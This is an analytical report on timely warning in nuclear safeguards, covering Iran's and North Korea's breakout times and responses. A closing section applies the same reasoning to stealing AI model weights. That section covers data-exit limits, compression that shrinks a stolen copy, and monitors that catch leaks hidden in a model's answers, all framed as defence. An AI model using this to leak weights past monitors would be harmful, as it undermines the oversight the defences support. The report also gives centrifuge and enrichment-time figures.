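The declaration came so late because Iran had stopped applying modified Code 3.1 in February 2021. That rule requires a state to send design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility, while the older version normally requires it only 180 days before nuclear material arrives. The agency insists that the modified rule still binds Iran, but if Iran does not follow it, a plant could be well advanced before inspectors hear of it.

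In February 2026 Iran told the agency that this plant too had been attacked, but did not say whether it had held any uranium. On 13 November 2026, 17 months after the planned visit, the agency still did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnel complex at Isfahan. CSIS mentions another suggested location, a very deep site known as Pickaxe Mountain.

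The plant may be just an empty hall, since Iran stated only an intention in its letter. But if diplomats are right about the tunnels, the hall is close to much of the 60% uranium. The Institute's 12-day estimate assumed no more than about 700 centrifuges, a small number for a country where inspectors have not monitored centrifuge production since 2021. The Congressional Research Service notes that neither the agency nor the American government has publicly described evidence of secret enrichment.

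### Nine months to a year

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader, and a truce followed on 7 April. The strikes mainly hit conventional military targets but also damaged the entrance buildings at Natanz and a heavy-water plant. In May, *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say* (Arab News, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that American agencies thought Iran would need about nine months to a year to build a weapon, the same as their estimate after the June 2025 strikes.

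The "less than one week" estimate of May 2025 covers only producing the uranium for a weapon, while the estimate of nine months to a year also covers building the weapon, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of the bombing. The comparable earlier estimate, from the same sources, is three to six months, which implies that the strikes added about six months.

Nobody can work out the new breakout time from the total either. If Iran enriched the uranium and built the device at the same time, the total would depend mostly on whichever took longer. Before the war, that was clearly the device. Now it could be the uranium, because Iran has to rebuild its cascades, or still the device, because Israel killed leading nuclear scientists and bombed the plant for making uranium metal. An estimate of nine months for the total is compatible with a breakout time of six weeks or eight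 months.

Other estimates made after June 2025 differ partly because they measure different things:

| Estimate | Time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| DIA, as PISM reports it | 3–4 months | Rebuilding Iran's nuclear capabilities |
| CIA, as PISM reports it | 12–24 months | A first warhead |
| CSIS, if Iran can still use its 60% uranium | 1–3 months | Weapons-grade uranium for one weapon |
| CSIS, if its 20% and 60% uranium is lost or buried | At least 6–12 months | Weapons-grade uranium for one weapon |

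CSIS's shorter estimate assumes Iran has thousands of centrifuges stored elsewhere. Installing nine cascades would take about six weeks, and enriching enough uranium for one weapon would take another five to ten days. Most of the time would therefore be spent on installation, which inspectors would have a chance of seeing if they knew where to look.

### Late 2026

In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding, in which Iran "reaffirms that it shall not procure or develop nuclear weapons". American and Iranian officials said during the year that Iran had not resumed enrichment, but the agency couldn't confirm this. Since the second war, inspectors have returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power station, which runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%. They were there in early June and from 12 to 15 September.

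The agency's November report showed little progress. According to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran refused to discuss further inspections while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and wanted assurances that what it told inspectors would stay confidential. Iran's concern is reasonable, since details of where the uranium is would help anyone planning to bomb or seize it. But the safeguards agreement doesn't make inspections conditional on the absence of threats, as Grossi had told Iran in February.

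At the board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports their joint complaint that the agency had lacked continuity of knowledge of the HEU for a year and a half. They also cited Grossi as saying that no technical obstacle kept inspectors from the bombed sites.

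### Estimating without measurements

Until June 2025 inspectors supplied the main inputs to a breakout estimate, the uranium stock and the number of centrifuges at the declared plants. Now analysts have to assume those too. The next table shows how much the enrichment time for one SQ at 90% depends on them, assuming that each surviving centrifuge is already installed and does 5 SWU a year. The right-hand column treats Iran's large stock of LEU as 3.67% enriched, with 1.5% tails.

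| Working centrifuges | Iran can reach its 60% uranium | Iran has only LEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | No breakout until it builds some | No breakout until it builds some |
| 174 (one cascade) | 26 days | 15 months |
| 696 (four cascades) | 7 days | 4 months |
| 2,000 | 2 days | 6 weeks |

Satellite images cannot rule out any of these cases, because a few hundred centrifuges would fit inside a tunnel. Any estimate made now of how many days Iran needs depends on assumptions about how much usable uranium and how many centrifuges it has. Anyone quoting a single figure has assumed a value for each, usually based on secret intelligence that outsiders can't check. That figure can still be useful to a government with good intelligence, but the public can no longer use it to judge how much warning to expect.

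The uncertainty about Iran's centrifuges is worse than the uncertainty about its uranium. If Iran has not enriched since June 2025, its 60% stock cannot be much larger than 440.9 kg. There is no such upper limit for centrifuges after more than five years of unmonitored production. Lawfare treats the missing centrifuge history and the loss of access after the strikes as separate gaps that need different solutions and legal powers. Inspectors could weigh the uranium again within weeks of returning, but to work out how many centrifuges Iran made, they would need its production records, access to its workshops and some way of checking both.

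Inspectors may not be able to account even for all the uranium, because bombs may have ruptured some of the cylinders or buried them where nobody can safely dig. One SQ is less than a tenth of the stock, so if inspectors found 399 kg, the missing 42 kg could have leaked into the rubble at Fordow as gas, or it could have been hidden and be enough for a weapon.

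## What follows detection, and what is done when warning cannot come in time

In North Korea and Iran, governments took years to respond after inspectors had noticed something wrong, while conversion times run from days to months.

### From an anomaly to a sanction

Inspectors find anomalies every year, and nearly all have ordinary explanations. In 1982 the IAEA made almost 1,700 inspections and processed about 655,000 items of information. It attributed most of the discrepancies to printing errors, misunderstandings, poor measurements and faulty instruments. Its staff therefore look for an innocent cause before they accuse anyone, and at Tokai the search took more than two years.

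If they find none, the agency's head reports to the Board of Governors, which now has 35 member states. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the Board can act without proof that a state has diverted anything. It is enough that the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", for instance because a state keeps turning inspectors away. This is useful because a state that hides material well may leave no proof.

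Under the agency's founding statute, the Board calls on the state to remedy the breach "forthwith" and reports it to all member states, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still does not comply within a "reasonable time", the Board can stop technical help, ask for the return of anything the agency supplied, and suspend the state's membership. These penalties are mild, and only the Security Council can authorize force or oblige every country to impose sanctions. Either step requires nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. Neither the Board nor the Council has a fixed deadline for acting.

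In 1983 the IAEA noted that collective sanctions against Italy in the 1930s and Southern Rhodesia in the 1960s had not been very effective. It therefore expected individual governments' reactions to a detected breach to matter more, but observed that governments are very reluctant to say in advance how they would punish one. A state planning a diversion thus can't know the penalty and may reasonably hope it will be small.

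### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé, a strategist at the RAND Corporation who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, pointed out this gap before the IAEA had carried out any inspections. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He developed the argument in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?", written mainly about the proposed ban on nuclear tests. He wrote that negotiators were preoccupied with detecting violations and had neglected what would happen afterwards. A violator might be able to discourage the reaction, get around it or put up with it.

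According to Brad Roberts's *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (2001), Iklé expected little from world opinion because "memory is so short". He thought political and economic sanctions would impress cautious governments more than adventurous ones. Sanctions would also be hard to sustain, because the injured country would usually have other policies it did not want to jeopardize.

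Iklé divided military responses into restorative and punitive measures. Restorative measures return the injured side to where it would have been without the treaty, for example by resuming its own nuclear tests. They deter poorly because a state loses nothing by trying to cheat. Even if inspectors catch nine cheats in ten, those nine end up no worse off than before and the tenth gains an advantage. Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than if it had kept the agreement, but they also burden the punishers, who have to spend more on defence and accept a greater risk of an arms race. A violator that doubts they will accept these burdens has little reason to fear detection.

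Forty years later, Roberts found some grounds for more optimism. The United States had joined more than 30 arms control agreements, many of which had their own bodies for handling breaches, and the Security Council had become the court of last resort. But he also identified two obstacles that Iklé had not foreseen, both of which lengthen the response. First, a breach of a global treaty threatens only some of its members. Middle Eastern states had shown little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states little interest in Iraq's. Second, American allies had come to distrust American evidence, partly because Washington never persuaded its critics that a Sudanese factory it bombed in 1998 had been making weapons. Roberts added that some governments must find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to act on it.

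### Wohlstetter's case for timely warning

The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in 1976 that safeguards were wrong to focus on detecting diversion. A country, he said, could lawfully accumulate separated plutonium or HEU, work on a bomb design at the same time, and come within hours of a weapon without diverting anything. Inspectors would have nothing to report until the last step. He compared such a country with the United States in the spring of 1947, when it was the world's only nuclear power. The American bombs were then in pieces, even a skilled team would have needed several days to assemble one, and the country had no skilled teams.

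The United States supplied some of the material. Between mid-1968 and the spring of 1976, it exported almost 700 kg of HEU and about 100 kg of plutonium to Japan for research, and roughly four times as much HEU and three times as much plutonium to West Germany.

Wohlstetter concluded that warning should concern a government's approach to a bomb and should come early enough for other governments to act. No inspection can give such warning for material that is only days from use in a weapon. He therefore wanted the rules to keep states without nuclear weapons further away from such material. His standard is more demanding than the IAEA's. According to *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the "Timely Warning" Standard* (Greenberg, 2019), the agency does not regard timely warning as its job and aims only to detect a diversion within the conversion time.

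The *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978* put the stricter standard into American law. The standard covers spent fuel that the United States supplied, or that a country produced with American nuclear equipment. The energy secretary may not approve reprocessing of this fuel at a new plant, or the transfer of more than 500 grams of the resulting plutonium to a state without nuclear weapons, if this would significantly increase the risk of proliferation. In judging this risk, the secretary must give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would have timely warning of a diversion "well in advance of the time" at which the state could make a nuclear explosive.

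Elsewhere the Act commits the United States to seek timely detection, timely sharing of the information and timely use of agreed procedures, which correspond closely to detection, confirmation and response. It also directs the government to negotiate common sanctions in advance, but governments have never agreed on a general list of them.

The Act did not say how many days' warning would be enough, and Greenberg describes how successive administrations used that discretion. Under President Carter, officials reviewed each request separately. In 1984 the Reagan administration began giving 30-year advance approvals, starting with Swedish and Norwegian fuel that Britain and France would reprocess. GAO found the administration's reading of the standard legally permissible, but saw reason for careful scrutiny if the reprocessing took place in a state without nuclear weapons.

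The Reagan administration based its finding of timely warning for the 1987 agreement with Japan on technical, industrial and political factors. Greenberg quotes GAO's reply that nobody could say with confidence that conversion times, safeguards and political relations would assure warning for 30 years. The Senate still let the agreement stand, by 53 votes to 30.

Greenberg has a good case on the wording of the Act. If a country's general trustworthiness counted as timely warning, Congress would have had no reason to list warning as a separate factor. But the administration also chose, as governments often do, to accept less warning from a country it trusted. That is reasonable as long as the trust is justified, but the warning would be needed only if the trust were misplaced.

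### How long governments have taken

North Korea's safeguards agreement entered into force in April 1992. The government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but the IAEA's analysis of samples from Yongbyon, its main nuclear centre, pointed to several rounds of reprocessing. These were the main steps that followed:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| By September 1992 | The IAEA finds that its samples contradict the declaration |
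| February 1993 | The agency demands access to two suspected waste sites |
| 12 March 1993 | North Korea gives notice that it will leave the NPT |
| 1 April 1993 | The Board finds a breach and refers it to the Security Council |
| 11 May 1993 | The Council asks North Korea to reconsider, without imposing sanctions |
| October 1994 | North Korea agrees with the United States to freeze its plutonium production |
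| December 2002 | North Korea breaks the seals at Yongbyon and expels the inspectors |
| 10 January 2003 | It announces its withdrawal from the NPT |
| 12 February 2003 | The Board refers the matter to the Council again, and the Council takes no action |
| 9 October 2006 | North Korea tests a nuclear device |
| 14 October 2006 | The Council imposes its first sanctions on the nuclear programme |

The IAEA's alarm in 1992 came late, because North Korea had separated the plutonium before inspectors arrived. The response still achieved something, because the 1994 agreement kept about 8,000 spent fuel rods, containing roughly 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, under seal for eight years. Brad Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, who negotiated the agreement for the United States, considered sanctions instrumental in North Korea's decision, although the Security Council had only discussed them.

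The events of 2002 and 2003 are a better test of timeliness. Inspectors were living at the site, so they detected the breach immediately, and North Korea made no secret of it, so confirmation took no time either. Better inspections could not have helped. North Korea said it had finished reprocessing the rods by the end of June 2003, about six months after it expelled the inspectors, and American visitors found the storage pond empty the following January. During those months the United States went to war in Iraq, and China opposed sanctions on North Korea.

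Iran's case moved slowly for different reasons. In August 2002 an exile group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz, and the IAEA's head visited it the following February. In November 2003 the agency reported that Iran had hidden nuclear work for many years. The Board delayed a formal finding of non-compliance because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, which had agreed to suspend enrichment. Iran resumed uranium conversion in August 2005, and the Board made its finding that September. It reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. In July the Council demanded that Iran halt enrichment, and on 23 December 2006 it imposed its first sanctions, 52 months after the disclosure.

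This figure understates how effective the response was, since the suspension held Iran back for part of that time. In December 2006 Iran was running 328 centrifuges in two small cascades. At 0.9 SWU a year each, they would have needed about 18 years to produce enough HEU for one weapon from natural uranium. The sanctions came long before Iran could have made a weapon because its enrichment program was still at such an early stage.

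### The return of sanctions in 2025

The negotiators of the 2015 deal tried to keep the Security Council from responding too slowly. Normally the Council has to vote for sanctions, and a permanent member can veto them. Under the resolution that endorsed the deal, a party could instead notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The old sanctions would then return automatically after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief, and any permanent member could veto its continuation. Before notifying the Council, the parties were supposed to go through a dispute procedure of about 35 days. The whole process would take about 65 days, well short of the breakout time of seven months to a year.

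Britain, France and Germany sent the notification on 28 August 2025. A resolution to continue the relief won only four votes on 19 September, and the sanctions returned on schedule on the evening of 27 September, New York time. But Iran had first exceeded the deal's limits more than six years earlier, in July 2019, and inspectors had lost track of its HEU by the time the Europeans acted. The United States had tried to use the procedure in 2020, and most of the Council refused to recognize the attempt because Washington had already left the deal. Russia and China called the 2025 return of sanctions void, so it was doubtful how fully they would apply them.

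The table compares the length of each response with the time a violator would need. The first three times in the right-hand column are either IAEA conversion times or records of what had happened, so they describe a well-prepared state, which Iran in 2006 was not.

| Response | Time taken | Time the violator needed |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea, discrepancies to first nuclear sanctions | 14 years | None for the plutonium, which it had already separated |
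| North Korea, expulsion of inspectors to first nuclear sanctions | 46 months | 1–3 months |
| Iran, disclosure of Natanz to first sanctions | 52 months | 3–12 months |
| Iran, first breach of the deal's limits to return of sanctions | 75 months | Less than a week to enrich the uranium, by May 2025 |
| Iran, notification to return of sanctions | 30 days | The same |

Even 30 days is longer than the conversion time for plutonium metal or separated compounds. These figures cover only the time until sanctions are imposed, and sanctions usually take months or years to do economic damage. Force can be faster, but the 2025 strikes left the location of Iran's uranium less certain than before.

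### Making the violator slower

Since governments can't count on responding within weeks, they have looked for ways to make timely warning less necessary. One is to keep material in a form that takes longer to turn into a weapon. The IAEA estimates that the fresh HEU used to fuel some research reactors could be converted into weapon components in one to three weeks, compared with three to twelve months for LEU. Since 1978 the United States has helped to convert dozens of reactors from HEU to LEU. The difficulty is mainly technical, because the new fuel has to contain more uranium in the same space, and some high-performance reactors still lack a suitable fuel.

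The same reasoning favours leaving plutonium in spent fuel. Wohlstetter estimated in 1976 that a plant for extracting plutonium from fresh mixed-oxide fuel would cost about $235,000, while one for spent fuel would cost $75 million to $100 million. A country that forgoes reprocessing gives up some energy and has to store the spent fuel, but any government that wants the plutonium would need a large, conspicuous project to extract it.

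In 1946 American planners hoped to "denature" plutonium by leaving it in the reactor until it contained too much of an unwanted isotope for a bomb. They expected this, together with international control, to give two to three years' warning. Scientists soon qualified the claim, and the IAEA now treats such plutonium as direct-use material.

Another method is to cap a country's stocks and enrichment capacity, as the 2015 deal did. If $t$ is the time other governments need to detect a breakout, confirm it and respond, the largest acceptable capacity is

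$$C_{\max} = \frac{W}{t},$$

where $W$ is the separative work the state still has to do. With the deal's limit on LEU, $W$ was about 4,415 SWU. Allowing one year for $t$ gives a capacity of 4,415 SWU a year, close to what the deal permitted. But if the response took 52 months, as it did after 2002, the limit would be about 1,000 SWU a year, or some 1,100 of Iran's oldest centrifuges. A large power reactor needs more than 100,000 SWU a year. A cap low enough to allow for the slowest responses would therefore leave a plant with no industrial purpose, which is an argument for having no plant at all.

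### Banning the plants

Cochran argues that states without nuclear weapons should not have enrichment plants, reprocessing plants of pilot scale or larger, or as much as one SQ of unirradiated direct-use material. He would also ban small-scale reprocessing research in these countries, because it trains specialists in plutonium chemistry and provides shielded rooms that a weapons programme could use.

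The ban would give earlier warning, because a state that wanted weapons would first have to build a plant, and the construction would itself be a violation. Illicit purchases would also be easier to recognize, because the state could not claim that imported centrifuge parts were for a lawful plant. But Cochran himself thinks a plant with a few hundred centrifuges is easy to hide, so the ban would still depend on somebody finding it.

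The political objections are strong. The NPT recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and many governments believe that this includes enrichment. Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil would have to close their enrichment plants, while the five nuclear-weapon states could keep theirs. In 1978 the US Congress told the president to seek an international fuel authority that would guarantee supplies to countries that, in return, built no new enrichment or reprocessing plants, but other governments never agreed to create it.

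Individual countries have accepted such a ban. The United Arab Emirates renounced both technologies in a 2009 agreement with the United States and imports the fuel for its power reactors. North and South Korea made the same promise to each other in 1992, but the North later broke it, first in secret and then openly.

### Sharing ownership and watching continuously

Multinational ownership leaves the plant running but makes it harder for one government to misuse. Foreign staff would probably notice a change in operation, and a government that seized the plant would be taking its partners' property. Confirmation would be quick, and the partners would have a direct reason to respond. The American plan of 1946 went furthest, proposing an international authority that would own all dangerous nuclear activities. The proposal was based on the view that inspection of nationally owned plants would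 be unworkable. The Soviet Union rejected it.

The best-known working example of shared ownership is Urenco, founded by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands in the early 1970s. The main drawback is that sharing a plant can spread the technology. Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch contractor in the 1970s and used them in Pakistan's weapons programme. Shared ownership also can't physically prevent a host country from seizing the plant. In 2025 American and Iranian negotiators discussed a regional enrichment consortium, but Iran insisted on enriching on its own territory, where it could have seized the plant.

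Continuous monitoring, whether by resident inspectors or by instruments that transmit their readings, can cut detection time to hours. It does not slow the violator or speed up other governments' response, as North Korea showed in 2002. It is most useful when the violator still has months of work to do. It also requires the state's consent, and companies worry about their trade secrets. Kuperman and colleagues describe how inspectors visiting Brazil's enrichment plant at Resende in 2004 found large parts of it hidden behind walls and coverings. Brazil and the agency agreed on access later that year.

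### Stopping a theft while it is happening

Thieves pose a different problem, because a state can use force against them on the spot. Physical protection therefore aims to prevent the material from leaving. After the first reliable alarm, the remaining barriers have to hold the thieves up for longer than the guards need to arrive:

$$t_{\text{barriers after alarm}} > t_{\text{guards}}.$$

Suppose thieves need 12 minutes to get from the outer fence to the material and away, and guards need eight minutes to reach them. A sensor at the fence gives the guards four minutes to spare. If the first working sensor is on the vault door, with five minutes of the theft left, the guards arrive three minutes too late. Cameras inside the vault would record the theft but not stop it. Operators have to place sensors farther out, strengthen the barriers that thieves reach after setting off the alarm, or station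 the guards closer.

This protection is expensive because people have to be ready at all hours for something that almost never happens. It can also weaken over time. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge and reached the outer wall of a building that stored HEU. Sensors detected them, but a camera was out of order and guards had become used to false alarms. Insiders are harder to stop because they may have permission to pass the barriers. This protection also doesn't help against diversion by the state, which employs the guards.

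### When late detection still deters

The case against demanding timely warning is that a violator might not want to be discovered even after it has a bomb. For this reason, the IAEA thought in 1983 that a state would rather leave the NPT on three months' notice than divert material abruptly and be discovered at the next inventory. The agency held that safeguards should make secret diversion risky enough that a state would prefer another route. Open withdrawal would give warning, and might bring economic, political or even military consequences.

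There is some historical support for this view. Wohlstetter noted that forecasts of rapid nuclear spread had been wrong because they counted the countries able to build a bomb and overlooked whether they wanted one. One study from around 1960 suggested there might be ten new nuclear powers within five years, but only three more countries tested a device in the 22 years after Britain did. In the 1970s, South Korea and Taiwan gave up plans to acquire reprocessing plants under pressure from the United States, on which both relied for their defence. A government that relies on its partners in this way has a great deal to lose if they discover a weapons programme, whether before or after it has a weapon.

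Inspections can also make violations less attractive in ways that do not depend on the speed of detection. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) sets out a model in which verification affects both the probability of detection and how much the evader gains from the evasion. A state hiding its plant, for example, may have to build a smaller one and run it more cautiously.

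But late detection needs a much heavier penalty to deter. Let $G$ be the value of the weapon to the state, $L$ the penalty after detection, and $p$ the probability of detection. If detection comes in time to stop the weapon, the state gets $G$ only when inspectors miss the diversion. If detection comes too late, the state keeps the weapon in either case. Diversion is then a bad bet under these conditions:

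| | Condition for deterrence | Smallest penalty if $p$ is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Detection in time | $pL > (1-p)G$ | About 5% of the weapon's value |
| Detection too late | $pL > G$ | About 105% of the weapon's value |

In this example, late detection requires a penalty 20 times as large. Even certain detection would not be enough unless the penalty exceeded the full value of the weapon. The model also keeps the penalty the same once the weapon exists, which is generous because other governments will be more cautious about attacking a nuclear-armed state and may eventually tire of isolating it, as Iklé expected. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, less than 18 years after the first test.

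The three months' notice is also less reassuring than the IAEA suggested. A state that already holds separated plutonium could use the notice period to finish its preparations, and by the agency's estimates it would need at most three weeks to make the components afterwards. North Korea did not observe the full period. It suspended its first notice in June 1993, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, and in January 2003 it claimed it needed to wait only one more day.

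Late detection is therefore most likely to deter a government that depends on trade and allies, expects to be in power for years, and would need many weapons before it felt safe from retaliation. It is least likely to deter one that is already isolated or urgently wants a single bomb. In late 1990, for example, Iraq was already under UN sanctions for invading Kuwait and faced possible war, so it had little more to lose if inspectors discovered the missing fuel at their next visit in May.

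## Theft of AI model weights: a breach complete once the copy is made

Stealing an AI model means copying its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The weights are stored in a computer file, and copying leaves the original unchanged, so an inventory will show no loss. The nearest equivalent to a material balance is a log of who has read the file, but the owner's servers read it constantly to run the model, so one extra read is much harder to notice than a missing fuel assembly.

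The owner of stolen weights can't get the copy back. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and about a week later someone posted a copy online. Meta asked websites to remove it but had no way to delete the copies people had already downloaded.

In the nuclear cases the violator still has work to do after taking the material, and that work gives others time to react. A thief with suitable computers can run stolen weights almost at once. Detection, confirmation and response therefore have to fit into the time it takes to get the data out:

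$$t_{\text{detection}} + t_{\text{confirmation}} + t_{\text{response}} < t_{\text{removal}}$$

A company that trusts the alarm can cut its own connections within minutes, without waiting for a vote. Stopping a theft partway through also greatly limits the damage, because part of a model is far less useful than the whole.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) sorts thefts by speed. A fast theft ends before anyone can intervene. An intermediate one takes days or weeks, which gives security staff a chance to notice and stop it. A slow one takes months or years, and the stolen model may no longer be worth having by the end.

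### What still takes time

Model weights can be copied out quickly if nothing limits the transfer. A line carrying ten gigabits a second can move one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes), a plausible size for a large model, in about 13 minutes.

The thief then needs computers to run the model. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, so one or two such servers could hold the model and serve a small number of users. A state with its own data centres would not have to wait, while a criminal group might need days or weeks to rent or buy the machines. Serving millions of people would take far more hardware, but many harmful uses don't require that.

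A stolen model also loses value over time, because some companies publish their models' weights and anyone can eventually download something as good. The lag between these open-weight models and the best closed ones roughly measures how long a theft stays valuable. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag on a common scale that combines many tests. For each open-weight model, he found when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.

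The more useful figure for a thief is how far the open model trailed on the day its weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, reached the same score. Someone who stole Fable 5.1 on its first day would have been ahead of the free alternatives for about nine weeks. The gap was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different scale, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. A stolen copy of a publicly released model therefore seems to keep its lead for about two to four months.

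That is much less than the "potentially years of technological advantage" that a thief could erase according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field. Both estimates may be right, because they may concern different models. Raschka counts from the day a closed model became public, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A model stolen before its release would keep its lead longer. An average over many tests can also hide skills in which open models lag further.

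A stolen model's aging matters even less if the thief uses the model to build its successor. This is the main case in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for laboratories whose models are close to doing AI research on their own. A thief with enough computing power could have such a model work on improving itself, and a two-month lead might then be very valuable.

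### Limits on outgoing data

Since the thief needs so little time after the copy is out, the obvious place to add delay is the exit. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, state the principle: if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. The defender doesn't have to foresee the attack. If the smallest useful copy has size $M$ and the limit is $r$ a day, removal takes at least

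$$t_{\text{removal}} = \frac{M}{r}.$$

A company can choose the delay it wants and calculate the limit on outgoing data that would produce it, as with a cap on enrichment capacity. To make the theft of a one-terabyte model take 130 days, the longest of the gaps above, it would have to limit outgoing data to about 7.7 gigabytes a day. The limit has to apply to all exits combined, because a hundred servers, each allowed 10 gigabytes a day, could send out the whole terabyte in one day.

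Limiting outbound data also restricts legitimate users, because their answers leave by the same route. A thousand words of plain English take up about 6 kilobytes, so a limit of 10 gigabytes a day would allow about 1.7 million answers of that length. That would be enough for a laboratory's own staff but not for a popular public service, since providers often move hundreds of gigabytes a day, and pictures, sound and video take up far more space than text.

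A company can set the limit lower if it compresses its answers before they leave, because ordinary text compresses very well and weights generally compress less well. Rinberg, Carrell and their co-authors also tried a much more drastic method, in which a small model writes the answer and the large one only answers ten yes-or-no questions about it. Of the problems that only the large model could solve at first, the small model then solved 23 to 72% on easier tests and 7 to 38% on harder ones. Much of the gain came from the small model checking its own work, since it improved on most of the tests even when it answered its own questions. Limiting the large model to ten bits per answer would stop almost any theft of weights, but most customers would probably go elsewhere.

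Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that an intruder who controls the software can't raise it. They describe it as a hard cap that holds even if every alarm fails. The cap depends on the model being much larger than the answers that have to leave, and they acknowledge that a laboratory where it isn't needs other protection. The draft gives no figure for the limit. They ask for one that makes theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", so each laboratory has to decide how long theft would have to take.

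The weak point is $M$. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief could work with a much smaller copy than defenders had assumed, which could cut the removal time from months to days. Their main experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, so it is uncertain exactly how far a current leading model could be compressed. A careful defender would still base the limit on the smallest copy that might work.

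### An illustration with invented numbers

Brown and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the defender has the same chance $p$ of noticing the theft on each day that it lasts. Over $t$ days the chance of noticing it at all is then

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^t.$$

Suppose a hypothetical laboratory has a one-terabyte model, 10 gigabytes can leave each day, and the daily chance of detection, $p$, is 3%. Removing the model takes 100 days, and the chance of detection over that time is $1 - 0.97^{100}$, or about 95%. If the copy is a tenth of the size, removal takes ten days and the chance falls to about 26%.

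The right-hand column of the table allows three days to confirm the alarm and cut the connection, so detection counts only if it comes at least three days before the copy is complete.

| Size of copy | Daily limit | Removal time | Noticed before the end | Noticed in time to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB | 10 GB | 100 days | 95% | 95% |
| 100 GB | 10 GB | 10 days | 26% | 19% |
| 100 GB | 1 GB | 100 days | 95% | 95% |

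The defender can offset the smaller copy by cutting the limit to 1 gigabyte a day. To restore the 95% through better monitoring alone, the defender would have to raise the daily chance of detection from 3% to about 26%. Lowering the limit is probably easier where users can tolerate it, because a company can set the limit directly, while nobody knows the true value of $p$.

With a 3% chance of detection each day, half of all intrusions would still be unnoticed after 23 days. If security staff found half of them within ten days instead, $p$ would be 6.7%, and they would catch the ten-day theft half the time.

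The formula overstates slow defenders' chance of detecting a theft because it treats each day as independent. Whatever hides a theft one day will often hide it the next, like the stuck gauge at THORP. If there is a one-in-five chance that the monitoring can't see a particular theft at all, then 100 days give a detection chance of about 76%, and more days can't raise it above 80%. The hard limit still helps in that case, since it delays the thief whether or not the monitoring works.

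### How soon a leak shows

Researchers have begun to measure how quickly a defender could notice weights being leaked through a model's own answers, the one channel that a public service can't close. In a 2025 paper on verification, Rinberg and colleagues propose that the company keep a second, trusted server that repeats requests the public server has already answered, using the same settings, and compares the results. If someone has tampered with the public server to leak data, its output must differ somewhere from what the model would normally have written.

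Honest servers depart from it too. Tiny rounding differences between machines sometimes change which word the model produces, so the detector has to separate suspicious differences from harmless ones. On one model with 30 billion parameters, the method cut the amount of information that could leave unnoticed by more than 99.5%. At that rate, extracting a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out about a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

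Two hundred days is longer than any of the gaps above, so a thief limited to that rate would probably finish with a model no better than a free one. But stealing a copy ten times smaller would take 20 days. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. For a busy service, that difference determines whether staff can investigate the alarms.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) addresses false alarms. A test that checks each word separately will eventually flag an honest server if it runs long enough. Their method instead accumulates weak evidence from one answer to the next, much as sequential tests do with plutonium balances.

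A simplified version shows how it works. Suppose that one answer in ten from an honest server contains a suspicious difference. The monitor starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 5.5 after an answer with such a difference, and halves it after an answer without one. On an honest server the average multiplier is

$$0.1 \times 5.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 1,$$

so the score has no tendency to grow. It behaves like the purse of a gambler in a fair game, who starts with one dollar and has at most one chance in 200 of ever holding $200, however long the game goes on. The monitor raises the alarm at 200. If a leak makes half of the answers suspicious, the score typically grows by a factor of about 1.66 per answer and reaches 200 after ten or eleven.

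The real monitor averages seven such scores, each using a different definition of suspicious behaviour. It also allows for the chance that the honest rate was underestimated at the start. The probability that the monitor raises any false alarm, however long it runs, is at most 1%.

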